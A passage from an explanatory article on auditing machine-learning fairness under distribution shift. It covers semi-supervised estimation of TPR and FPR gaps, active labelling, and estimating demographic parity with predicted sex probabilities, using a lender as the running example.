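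Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries. They had a confirmed diagnosis for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, Infairness cut the variance of the estimated differences in TPR and FPR between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, which is like increasing the number of labelled patients from 872 to about 1,540. The audit found no statistically significant difference between the groups, but the true differences for these patients were unknown. In simulations where the truth was known, with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled people, the estimates had little bias and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. With 100 labelled people, only about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals contained it less often than they should, as did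 those from the other methods.

This is direct evidence about fairness, unlike the tests of DEV, pseudo-labels and agreement. It also requires no assumption about how the source and target differ, because the labels come from the target. But the labelled people must be a random sample of the target, or at least random within each group. Hospitals can get such a sample by asking doctors to review randomly chosen records, but a lender would have to make the random loans described in the first section.

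The lender could learn more from each label by choosing whom to label. *AgentSSL* (2026) describes *active model selection*, which uses a limited labelling budget on the cases most useful for identifying the best model. For the lender, those might be applicants on whom the candidate models disagree. Because this sample is not random, the lender would have to correct for how it chose applicants before using their labels to estimate TPR.

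You et al. question using labelled target data for model selection when it often improves results more in training. Schumann et al. use a small labelled target sample in training for fairness. They prove a limit on how much larger the odds gap can be in the target population than in the source, which depends partly on how much the two populations differ within each combination of group and outcome. They then train a network to make its representations of each combination more alike across the two populations. The lender can't check that limit without target labels, and it would still have to choose among the trained models. The experience of Cygert et al. suggests keeping at least some labels for that choice, because poorly chosen settings can undo all of an adaptation method's gains.

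### When the applicants' sex is unknown too

All the methods so far need A in the target. Without it, the lender can't even measure the parity gap, because it can't count approvals separately for women and men. It can estimate the gap in much the same way as it estimated TPR, with a model that predicts each applicant's sex. If qᵢ is the predicted probability that applicant i is a woman, then

$$\widehat{AR}_{women} = \frac{\sum_i q_i \hat{Y}_i}{\sum_i q_i} \qquad \widehat{AR}_{men} = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)\hat{Y}_i}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}$$

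Suppose four applicants have a 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 chance of being a woman, and the candidate model approves the first two. The estimated acceptance rates are 1.5/2.0 = 0.75 for women and 0.5/2.0 = 0.25 for men, so the estimated parity gap is 0.50.

The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are calibrated and computed from every input that the candidate uses, because people with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their sex. It can be far off if the lender predicts sex from less information. Suppose the lender knows only that half of the applicants in a district are women, and the candidate approves half of the applicants there. The estimated parity gap for the district is 0, but the true gap could be as large as 1, because the candidate might approve all of the women and none of the men. Calibration could also fail when the lender moves to a new region, for instance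 if the relationship between phone type and sex is different there.

Estimating equalized odds is even harder, because the lender needs the probability that an applicant is a woman who will repay. Multiplying the probability that the applicant is a woman by the probability that the applicant will repay gives the right answer only if women and men with the same inputs are equally likely to repay. Otherwise the lender needs a separate prediction of repayment for each sex, and errors in predicting sex and repayment both affect the estimated gap.

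*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* tested how missing group labels affect which training method an audit recommends. It compared five methods on four US census tasks, with some or all of the race and sex labels hidden during training. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37% of cases. However, the recommendation changed in 54% of cases when the audit was rerun with all the labels and a different random seed, which also changed which people were in the sample. When every group label was hidden, a method that mixes training examples by group had no labels to use and became identical to ordinary training.

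The researchers hid the labels for A from the training methods but used the true labels to measure fairness and choose a model. These results therefore don't show that a lender who lacks A for both training and selection can choose a fair model.

Sex is much easier to collect than repayment, since applicants can report it at once. If 500 women and 500 men from a random sample of applicants answered, the lender could measure the parity gap with a standard error of about 0.03. But some people will decline to answer, and if the lender approves them at a different rate than others of their sex, the gap among those who answered will differ from the gap among all applicants.
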